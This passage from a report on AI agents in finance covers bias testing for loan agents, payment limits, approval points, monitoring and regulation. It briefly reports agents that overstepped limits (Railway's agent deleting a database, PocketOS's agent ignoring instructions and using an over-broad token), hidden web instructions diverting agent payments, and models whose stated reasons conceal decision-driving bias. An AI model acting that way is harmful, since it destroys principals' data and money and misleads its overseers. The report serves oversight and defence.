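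People also publicise failures for different reasons. Crane wanted to warn other firms, and Pash gained an audience. A less dramatic case may appear only on a support forum. In one such post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own agent had deleted a database after being asked to analyse a connection error. A firm that discovers a mistake privately may have good reason to keep quiet.

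Even the share of recorded cases that caused harm is easy to misread. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found actual harm in 184 of 487 records, or 38%. The registry mixes two very different kinds of record:

| Kind of record | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions and real-world attacks | 202 | 179 |
| Research demonstrations and vulnerabilities reported by researchers | 285 | 5 |

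If researchers published another 500 demonstrations, the 38% would fall by about half even if no agent became safer. Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or how well safeguards work. Too few sources give the amount lost to rank cases by it. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

### Why group bias rarely appears

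Group bias is much harder to report than a deleted database. If GPT-4 Turbo decided 100 real loan applications from Black applicants at the rates that Bowen and colleagues measured, it would refuse about 13. Roughly four would have been refused anyway, and the other nine would have lost a loan because of their race. None of the 13 could tell whether race was the reason, and each would have only a refusal letter to show a reporter.

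Incident collections can include discrimination. The OECD's definition of an incident covers violations of human rights, and the AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm to groups. But somebody must first document the discrimination by comparing many decisions, as Massachusetts officials could do when they investigated Earnest. The Agent Incident Registry excludes conventional systems that decide eligibility and audits of biased outputs, so the lack of loan discrimination in its records doesn't show whether lenders' agents treat applicants equally.

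## Statistical and internal tests for biased decisions

A tester looking for group bias can compare approval rates, with or without adjusting for risk, submit matched files, read the agent's explanations, or examine the model's internal numbers. Each method can miss bias that another would detect.

### Comparing approval rates

The simplest test needs only each applicant's group and the decision. Suppose the small lender's agent approves 80% of applicants in group A and 72% in group B. The adverse impact ratio is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. As a rule of thumb for hiring, American employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. At 0.90, the agent passes this four-fifths rule.

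The rule takes no account of how many people applied. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a random gap between two groups that the agent treats alike:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the approval rate for both groups combined (76% if the groups are equal in size).

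| Applicants per group | Standard error | z | Chance of a gap this wide from an agent that treats the groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 points | 1.3 | about 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 4.2 | about 1 in 36,000 |

By convention, a gap counts as more than chance if z is above 1.96, a result that an unbiased agent would produce about one time in 20. With 1,000 applicants per group, the gap is almost certainly real, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. With 100 per group, the sample is too small to tell whether the gap is real.

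A lender needs about 440 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If it receives forty applications a night, ten of them from the smaller group, it would take about a month to collect a sample with the same chance of detecting the gap, so detection is likely to take at least that long.

The four-fifths rule can also flag a fair agent or pass a biased one. With 20 applicants in each group, an agent whose underlying approval rate is 80% for both will produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in six by chance. When an agent approves nearly everyone, the ratio stays close to 1 even if refusal rates differ widely. Approval rates of 98% and 80% pass with a ratio of 0.82, although the agent refuses the second group ten times as often. GPT-4 Turbo would also have passed in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, with a ratio of 0.91.

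The rule's official standing is in doubt even for hiring. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, which enforces American job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. The Justice Department had already concluded that they violate the Constitution. According to the National Law Review, other agencies could keep applying them.

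### Why a gap in approvals isn't yet proof of bias

Suppose the lender sorts the 2,000 applications by financial strength:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files | 675 of 750 approved (90%) | 495 of 550 approved (90%) |
| Weak files | 125 of 250 approved (50%) | 225 of 450 approved (50%) |
| All files | 800 of 1,000 approved (80%) | 720 of 1,000 approved (72%) |

The agent treats equally strong files alike, and the whole 8-point gap comes from group B having more weak ones. The gap could still be disparate impact if the factors that make a file "weak" predict repayment poorly. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove fairness either. If group B had the stronger files, equal rates would mean the agent was holding group B to a higher standard.

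Real files differ in many ways at once, so analysts use regression to estimate how much each recorded factor, such as income or credit score, shifts the chance of approval. A separate term for the applicant's group estimates the gap that remains between applicants who match on every other recorded factor. The accuracy of that estimate depends on which factors are included, which is why researchers still disagree about the last 2 points of the American mortgage gap.

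Adding a factor can also hide bias. Suppose the labels "strong" and "weak" in the table are the agent's own ratings, and each group really had 750 strong files. The agent marked down 200 of group B's strong files, perhaps because it treats foreign bank statements as less reliable. Comparing applicants with the same rating shows no gap, although 80 people missed out on a loan because of the wrong ratings. An analyst should therefore adjust for facts that existed before the agent opened the file, such as a credit bureau score, and leave out anything the agent wrote.

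### Matched pairs on the live agent

A lender can avoid the problem of missing factors by running matched-pair tests on its own agent. It copies real files, changes the name on each copy, and submits both versions to the agent with the same model, instructions and tools that it uses for customers. The lender supplies stored tool results so the agent doesn't buy a second credit report, and blocks the final email so nobody receives an offer. Because the lender chooses the names, it doesn't need to know any real applicant's race.

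The test also needs far fewer cases, because each file serves as its own comparison. Suppose the agent refuses only the group B version in 3% of pairs and only the group A version in 1%, a 2-point gap. About 780 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a 2-point gap between approval rates of 80% and 78%, an auditor would need about 6,500 applicants in each group.

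Matched pairs miss disparate impact and any proxy that the tester didn't think to change. If the test relies on stored tool results, it will also have no reply to give when the agent asks only one version of the applicant for extra paperwork. That request is already unequal treatment, and it comes before any decision, so the tester should compare the agent's steps as well as its decisions.

Testing a simplified copy of the agent isn't enough to rule out bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that models making hiring decisions could look fair in simple tests but show race and gender bias of up to 12% once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be highly selective.

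### Searching for a less unequal rule

If a gap comes from a neutral rule, the lender must still ask whether a better one was available. In an American disparate impact case, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative that serves the firm equally well and burdens the group less. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why such alternatives are often available. Two models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, so one may approve more members of group B than the other does. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a fairer alternative exists in nearly every case of disparate impact.

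To search for a less discriminatory rule, the lender needs past applications, repayment records and each applicant's group. It trains many versions of its current rule with different inputs and settings, discards those that predict repayment noticeably worse, and picks the remaining version with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose the current rule correctly predicts repayment for 85% of past borrowers and approves 80% of group A and 72% of group B. Another version is correct for 84.5% and approves 79% of group A and 76% of group B. Switching to it raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.96 and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

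Nobody has settled how much accuracy a lender should give up for a less biased model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists the thresholds common in practice: within one or two percentage points of the current model's accuracy, within the current model's margin of error, or better than an earlier version of the lender's system.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, found an even wider range when they interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and suppliers in American finance. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest, allowing a performance difference of up to 1% or 2%. Most use "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and check the gap again. This method is weak when the remaining inputs can stand in for the missing one, and several interviewees considered it useless for complex models.

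Some firms accept no loss of performance to make a model fairer. Executives can also reject a fairer model as too expensive, since the fair lending team only advises. One interviewee asked why a firm that lets a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it can't accept a similar drop for fairness.

The model chosen from a large search owes its result partly to chance. With 1,000 applicants per group, random variation typically moves the gap between groups by about 1.9 percentage points, so the lender should measure the gap again on applicants who weren't used in the search. A lender that rents a language model can't retrain it thousands of times, but it can try different models, instructions and sets of documents. It can also have the agent only gather the facts and leave the decision to a scoring rule that the lender can retrain.

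### Reading the agent's explanation

Reading an agent's written reasons for a refusal can miss biases that those reasons leave out, though it seems to be an easier test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated biases that change a model's decisions.

One matched-pair test uses a language model to propose the features to test. The model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing the answers of the model under test, and suggests features that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. For each feature, the software then writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the tested model's explanation for either decision cites the feature as a reason.

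A feature counts as an unstated bias if the changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain and the explanations cite the feature in no more than 30% of those cases. Testing many features makes false alarms more likely, so the researchers divided the usual significance threshold by the number of features.

They applied the method to seven models and 2,500 synthetic loan applications:

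| Version of the application that did better | Models with an unstated bias | Extra approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal in tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

Claude Sonnet 4, the model in the last row, cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair with identical figures, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation at an approval point would have seen an ordinary argument about debt.

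This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one Bowen and colleagues found in older models, which penalised Black applicants. It is still group bias, because the finances didn't change. Some of the effect may come from other differences between the generated versions. An automated check rejected 42% of the proposed features for such flaws and probably missed a few.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. In 40 cases they instructed the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the method detected 34 of them. In another 40 the bias appeared openly in the model's reasoning, and the method correctly excluded all of them. They also ran the whole loan test five times on the smaller Gemma 3 12B and found a gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English in four runs.

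A model with no entry in a row may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, in loan cases to declare them irrelevant. The method counts this as mentioning the feature and so excludes it, even if the model acts on it. The method also can't find a bias that no person or machine proposes for testing. A lender would have to judge each finding for itself. English proficiency, for instance, is a weak predictor of repayment and can be a proxy for national origin.

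### Looking inside the model

Internal tests examine the numbers a model computes on its way to a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann studied models that treated Black and white names equally, but found racial information inside them that could reverse decisions when amplified. Comparing approval rates or matched pairs could not have revealed this information.

Karvonen and Marks use such patterns as a remedy. Let h be the list of numbers at one layer of the model, and let d be a direction of length one along which those numbers differ between groups. The method replaces h with:

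h′ = h − (h·d)d

This subtracts the part of h that lies along d and leaves everything else unchanged. Any bias that the model represents in a more complicated form remains.

Searching for a single "race" feature is less dependable. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features that people can try to name. None of the features that differed between the two sets of applications clearly corresponded to race. The information may be spread across many features, so failing to find a single race feature doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

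A lender can run these tests itself only on an open model, and depends on the provider for a commercial one. The FSB suggests that firms choose more explainable AI where feasible, or compensate with other controls.

### Testing again after every change

A test shows how an agent behaves on the day of the test, and the result may not hold later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well such results hold up over time. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university, name and pronouns, with the name and pronouns signalling gender and origin. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

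Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Its pattern of bias had changed significantly, even though the name referred to a dated version and the prompts were identical. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The models that replaced the other three also preferred founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. An old test may therefore still show the direction of a bias even if the size has changed.

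An elite degree isn't a protected characteristic and may well predict success, so these results show how long a test stays valid, not whether investors are fair. The 2025 run also didn't record which version answered each call, so Facchini had to rely on the code that made the requests.

Providers offered between zero and six months' notice of changes. In the two cases that Facchini could check, the providers didn't give the notice they had promised. New York City, by contrast, treats a bias audit of hiring software as valid for up to a year. Facchini recommends storing the model version with every response and retesting whenever the model changes, regardless of schedule.

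The lender changes its agent too. A new instruction can widen a racial gap, as it did in the mortgage experiments, and a new tool can supply new proxies, such as the shops on a bank statement. Memory is harder to control because it changes as the agent works. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs, and then set them tasks where those traits didn't matter. All eight models chose worse settings for their tools, with error rates of 38% to 83% across the models, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower.

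An agent's long-term memory can also carry group bias. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) proposes using a separate audit agent, without long-term memory, to check the main agent's recalled memories and label suspected bias before the main agent makes a decision. The reasoning is that labels make the bias explicit, and models already resist explicit bias.

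A freshly installed copy may behave differently from an agent that has been running for six months. For a matched-pair test, the lender should copy the agent's current memory and restore it before the agent reviews each version of an application. Otherwise, the first version could influence the decision on the second.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An unbiased agent fails a test at the usual threshold about one time in 20, so over twelve monthly tests it has a 46% chance of failing at least once. A threshold of one in 240 per test lowers that chance to about 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect. With matched pairs, it is simpler to repeat any failed test on new files.

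### Estimating race from names and addresses

Comparing approval rates and running a regression both require each applicant's demographic group, which lenders often don't know. Black and colleagues report that American lenders generally have self-reported race only for mortgages. Lenders could collect it for other loans, but the law would then require them to test for discrimination, which some would rather avoid.

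Most of them estimate race instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The first number is two thirds of the total, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 67%.

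Errors in these estimates of group membership make gaps look smaller. If the lender misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other, approval rates of 80% and 72% appear as 78.4% and 73.6%. The gap falls from 8 points to 4.8, the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.90 to 0.94, and detecting the difference takes about 1,200 applicants per group instead of 440. No comparable method exists for estimating characteristics such as disability.

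Even when a lender has demographic data, the people who build its models may not see it. Many firms give the data only to a separate compliance team because they fear that a modeller who knows applicants' race will be accused of disparate treatment. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the problem. Another firm lets its developers query a bias estimator but limits the number of queries, because enough of them would indirectly reveal the demographic data.

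### How often lenders run these tests

There is little evidence on how common these tests are. Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair lending law told Black and colleagues that their firm had a dedicated team, and nearly all believed they had to test their models. Firms usually rate a model's risk first and reserve the full disparate impact analysis for models that approve or price loans. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change in response to the results. Credit tests mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics.

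The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and none came from a smaller institution, so the interviews can't show what share of lenders test, let alone how many test AI agents. In the British survey, only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, which is a reason to doubt that thorough testing is routine.

According to the interviewees, regulators' examinations drove this work far more than lawsuits did. That pressure has weakened. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator of consumer lending, decided in April 2026 to stop using disparate impact under the main credit discrimination law. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

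Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the law itself as covering disparate impact. Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In the meantime, American lenders have less reason to compare approval rates, but they still have a reason to run matched-pair tests because disparate treatment remains illegal.

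## Limits, approvals and monitoring for agents' transactions

Tests for bias examine how an agent decides, while transaction controls act on the payment that follows. Suppose the small lender also has its agent pay suppliers, and a credit bureau sends a bill for £400. The agent reads the bill, enters an amount and a recipient, and sends the payment to the lender's bank, which passes on the money. The table shows what each control would do if the agent misplaced the decimal point and paid £40,000, or misread a digit and paid £440.

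| When it acts | Control | £40,000 instead of £400 | £440 instead of £400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | A separate account holding £2,000 | The payment fails | Goes through |
| Before the money moves | A signed permission to pay this bureau up to £600, once a month | The bank refuses it | Goes through |
| Before the money moves | An approval point for anything over £500 | Waits for a person | Goes through |
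| Afterwards | A log of the agent's actions | Stands out | Shows up only if somebody compares it with the bill |
| Afterwards | A stop switch | Prevents the next error | Prevents the next error, once somebody notices |
| Afterwards | Reversal | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method |

Tighter limits would catch smaller errors, but a £410 limit would also block a correct bill for £450 after a busy month.

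JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, describes eight practices for governing agents that cover many of the same topics. The bank says it is still building this framework and calls many of the practices "nascent". The letter therefore shows which practices a large bank considers sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they work.

### Money the agent can't reach

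In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents. According to Robinhood (2026), each customer opens a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. This limits losses without anyone having to predict whether the agent will misread a price or choose badly. If a customer deposits $500 and the agent can only buy shares with that money, the customer can lose $500 at most.

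The commands available to the agent limit it further. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists commands to look up accounts and prices, simulate an order and see any warnings, place an order, and cancel an open order. None sends money to anyone else. JPMorgan Chase recommends the same principle, least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The token that PocketOS's agent found gave it more access than that.

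An account's balance is no longer a firm limit on losses once the agent can borrow. Robinhood later built its own agent. The company's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent before release, warns that losses from trading with borrowed money can exceed the initial investment.

An agent's permission to read account data is separate from its permission to make transactions. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including holdings and past orders, but can trade in only one. The company's credit card for agents is stricter, letting the agent see only its own virtual card, according to *Agentic Credit Card*. Read-only access can't cause an unintended transaction by itself, but it can expose private data, which passes to the customer's chosen AI provider.

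### A signed record of what the principal authorised

A capped account limits how much an agent can spend but not what it buys. A shop that receives a valid card number can't tell whether the customer wanted the item. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a scheme that Mastercard developed with Google to give the shop, the card issuer and the customer the same record of what the customer authorised.

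The scheme relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed text. The customer's device signs a statement that sets the limits and identifies the agent's key. After choosing a purchase, the agent signs the final order and payment with that key. The payment network can then check that the customer set the limits, that this agent placed the order, and that the order falls within the limits. The customer's permission is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature is valid for about five minutes.

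Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), gives the example of a customer who wants a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. A computer can verify the amount and the shop, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a $290 order from the right shop with the wrong racket could still pass. The record would help the customer show what they had asked for, although the specification leaves it to others to handle disputes.

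An agent limited to $100 per payment can still spend $3,000 by paying 30 times. The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, a related Google protocol, therefore also includes a total budget. Before each payment, the software adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under the same permission, and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. With a total budget of $1,000, the eleventh payment of $100 fails. The protocol can also restrict who receives the money, how often the agent may pay, and on which dates.

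Separate budgets for each recipient limit total spending only if the number of recipients is also limited. The payment company Dakota explains in its documentation that a monthly cap of 10,000 for each of three recipients allows 30,000 in total, and adding a fourth recipient raises that to 40,000 without anyone changing a limit. An agent that could add recipients itself would have no effective cap on its total spending.

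The limits also depend on people entering the right numbers. AP2's specification defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so 20000 means $200, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment a hundred times too large, which is the kind of decimal error the limit is supposed to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known example of missing transaction limits involves ordinary software, a router with fixed rules that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges for the American brokerage Knight Capital. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), which regulates American financial markets, Knight moved a section of the router's code in 2005. This broke a function that nobody was meant to use any more, but the firm left it in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when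 the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function.

The router could no longer detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

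Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. The company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the 2010 market access rule. The law firm WilmerHale explains that the rule requires brokers to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset limits on credit and capital. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

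Either of two missing checks could have kept the loss small. The simpler one compares the number of orders leaving the router with the number customers placed. Brokers often split a large order into smaller ones, so suppose Knight had allowed 100 outgoing orders for each customer order, or 21,200. At the average rate of about 1,500 orders a second, the router would have reached that limit in 14 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to orders, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million.

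The other check limits the firm's total exposure. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, and Knight lost about 7% of that. If the router had stopped automatically when the positions reached $100 million, a 7% loss would have been about $7 million. Knight had financial limits, but it hadn't linked the account that received these trades to automated controls on the firm's overall exposure. According to the SEC, Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked as designed, and had done too little to examine what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

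An AI agent would need the same two checks. They count orders and add up money, so they work equally well on a language model and on a fixed program, and nobody has to know why the agent is misbehaving. They have to be automatic, since nobody can approve 1,500 orders a second.

### Approval points in practice

Slower agents can wait for a person's approval. In September 2026 Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, for customers with no technical knowledge. Customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, according to Robinhood (2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. The comparison site Finder notes that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents and that not all customers had them. On the credit card, customers who don't want to approve each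 purchase must set a monthly limit.

An agent can't skip the approval step if the brokerage's system holds every order until the customer presses a button. If the customer only tells the agent to ask first, the protection depends on the agent following instructions, and PocketOS's agent didn't follow its instructions.

A person asked to approve a transaction may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Michigan's fraud investigators may have done this when they accepted the computer's averaged income figures. Approvers also can't check a transaction properly if they see only what the agent displays. Someone asked to approve "Credit bureau, £440" would need to see the bill itself to spot the mistake.

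Reviewers also get little practice at finding errors when an agent is fairly accurate. At an error rate of 0.5%, an officer who approves every payment is right 199 times out of 200. JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms look at how often reviewers approve, change or override an agent's proposals, partly to detect rubber-stamping. A 100% approval rate could come from a careless reviewer or an excellent agent. The lender could find out which by adding a few payments with deliberate errors and blocking them before any money moves.

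In research published by Mastercard, only one in ten consumers were willing to let an agent complete a purchase without their approval. They may behave differently once approvals become a nuisance. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, which were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but Robinhood's figure covers all tool use, including requests for a share price. Even if only one use in 20 were an order, a customer who approved every order would have to respond about ten times a day.

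The design of some products makes approval impractical. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a strategy around the clock. If approval stays on, a trade that the agent proposes at 3 a.m. waits until the customer wakes up, and the price may have moved by then. A customer who wants overnight trading therefore has a strong reason to turn approval off.

Firms face the same problem on a larger scale. *Managing the Risks of Agentic AI Requires a Lens of Its Own* (Weldon, 2026) quotes the FSB's consultation on the "impracticality of real-time human monitoring" as firms use more agents. JPMorgan Chase would reserve human approval mainly for actions that are irreversible or have a high impact, and would require two people to approve some of them. Fewer requests should give reviewers more time for each, but actions that don't require human approval then need some other check.

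### Random and targeted spot checks

Suppose a manager reviews 1% of an agent's decisions, chosen at random, and recognises every error among them. Each error has a 99% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all of the first n errors escape is 0.99ⁿ. The chance that the manager has seen at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Errors so far | Chance that the manager has seen at least one |
|---|---|
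| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 300 | 95% |

An agent with 2,000 decisions and ten errors a day, as in the earlier cost comparison, takes 23 days to make 230 errors, which cost $9,200 at $40 each. A manager who recognises only half of the errors in the files would need 46 days for the same 90% chance of finding one. Reviewing 10% of decisions would shorten the wait to between two and three days, but would require reading 200 files a day. Finding one error may not be enough either, because a single wrong payment can look like an isolated slip.

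A manager can instead review the largest payments. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments a day, most of them around $50, and the manager has time to review 20. The table covers the case where the small errors aren't among the 20 largest payments.

| Fault | Cost | Review 20 at random | Review the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $50 payment goes out as $50,000 | $49,950 once | 1% chance of seeing it | Certain to see it |
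| Ten payments a day are $40 too high | $400 a day | About 10% chance each day | No chance |
| 200 payments a day are $3 too high | $600 a day | 88% chance each day | No chance |

Random review tends to find frequent errors and miss rare ones, regardless of their size, so it makes sense to divide review time between random payments and the largest ones. Reviewing ten of each would still be certain to include the $50,000 payment, and would have a 65% chance each day of revealing the $3 fault. Reviewing the largest payments before the money moves is better still, because it prevents the loss.

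A filter for unusual payments looks for signs such as a new recipient or an amount far from the usual one. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. Of 2,000 payments a day, ten of them wrong, it flags nine wrong ones and about 40 correct ones. A manager who reads all 49 finds nine errors a day, whereas reading 49 random payments a day would find one error about every four days. The filter is far more efficient than random checks if errors look unusual, but it misses a $3 overpayment to a regular supplier. About four out of five alerts are also false, and a manager who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss a real one.

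### A second AI system as the checker

A second AI system can check every payment against the bill and the principal's instructions, but the examples so far aren't encouraging. Dastidar's checker missed most faulty tasks, and the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop supervised leniently.

Shared errors limit what a checker can add. Let s be the share of the agent's errors that come from a mistake the checker would also make, such as misreading the same badly scanned bill. Let m be the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The share that gets past it is:

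s + (1 − s)m

Suppose the agent makes ten errors a day and the checker misses 20% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, two errors get through each day. If it shares half, six get through, including all five shared errors and one of the others. Adding a second checker that runs on the same model and misses the others independently would reduce that only to 5.2 on average, because it would also miss the five shared errors.

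Using another company's model as the checker may not help much, as Zhang's trading test showed. Giving the checker different information from the agent may help more. A checker that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the same bad argument, and one that reads the same web page is exposed to any hidden instructions on it, like those that diverted payments in Magentic Marketplace. The checker could instead receive only the principal's original instruction, the bill and the proposed payment.

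The lender doesn't need a second model for anything a simple rule can settle. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the amount with a limit and the recipient with a list, and persuasive text can't change the result. Card payments by agents already include this kind of check. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a network that compares each purchase with the customer's limits in real time. An AI checker is more useful for questions that such rules can't answer, such as whether a racket matches the customer's description.

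### Logs, stop switches and reversal

After a payment, the bank needs to know whether a person or an agent made it, but an agent that uses the customer's phone and login looks like the customer. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports on a 2026 panel at which Chris Ward, who runs business payments at the bank Truist, described building working agents in about ten minutes. Ward doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his own.

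Another panellist, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, listed four things for a bank to confirm: that the customer is the right person, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Giving each agent a separate identity helps with the second and third, but the fourth also requires a record of the instruction. JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms keep enough information to reconstruct who authorised an action and within what limits, even when one agent has passed the task to another. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did.

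A log reduces the detection delay only if somebody reads it or software reacts to it. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap. But under the terms for its employee test, disabling the agent doesn't cancel or reverse orders it has already submitted, and scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute. A customer in meetings all day might not look at the notifications until evening. By then, an agent that wrongly bought $100 of shares every minute would have spent $39,000 over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, if the account held that much.

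An automatic stop, often called a circuit breaker, works even when nobody is watching. The lender could set one to halt its agent after three failed attempts at the same task, or once a day's payments exceed twice the usual total. JPMorgan Chase adds that firms should assess whether an agent can detect trouble, avoid repeating a failing step, and hand the work to a person. The agent that ran up the $6,531 cloud bill did none of these things. However, a breaker that trips too easily leaves bills unpaid and applicants waiting.

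Whether a completed transaction can be undone depends on how the agent paid. Nobody could recall Lobstar Wilde's tokens. An investor can sell shares that an agent bought by mistake, but only at the current price. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), American consumers have much weaker protection for bank transfers than for credit card purchases. If a customer gives an agent the login details to make transfers, the law presumes that the customer authorised them, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. With a credit card, the customer can dispute a purchase that they don't accept or that doesn't arrive as agreed. An agent's limits should therefore be lower for payments that are harder to reverse.

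### Why these controls mostly miss group bias

Transaction controls flag payments that are too large, too frequent or unusual. A biased loan is usually none of these. If a lender's agent charges one group 50 basis points more, each loan still goes to the right person for a permitted amount. When the agent refuses an applicant, no money moves, so most of the controls are not triggered.

If the lender has a fixed price list, ordinary code can catch some of this bias by recalculating each rate from the applicant's credit score and loan size and blocking any offer that differs. The agent can't then raise a rate because of an applicant's name. The check doesn't help if the price list burdens one group without good reason, or if the agent has already distorted the inputs, for example by recording one applicant's income as unreliable.

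The controls can also introduce bias. Suppose the filter for unusual applications reacts to transfers abroad, and holds for two days 2% of applications from long-settled residents and 6% of those from recent immigrants. If an officer eventually approves the same share of applications from each group, the adverse impact ratio is 1 and the usual test shows no disparity. But recent immigrants are delayed three times as often, and some may take a more expensive loan elsewhere in the meantime. To detect this, the lender would have to compare holds and delays between groups as well as approvals.

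## What regulators recommend and who bears the loss

Most official guidance on AI agents in finance is voluntary. When an agent makes a costly mistake, older laws on payments, contracts and discrimination determine who pays.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board put out a draft list of 12 "sound practices" for using AI on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that the number stayed at 12. The June draft grouped them like this:

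| Practices | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The whole firm: the board's role, a framework for managing AI risks, clear responsibilities, and keeping staff's skills up to date |
| 5 to 10 | Each use of AI: the harm it could do, the choice of model, data, explainability, performance and human oversight |
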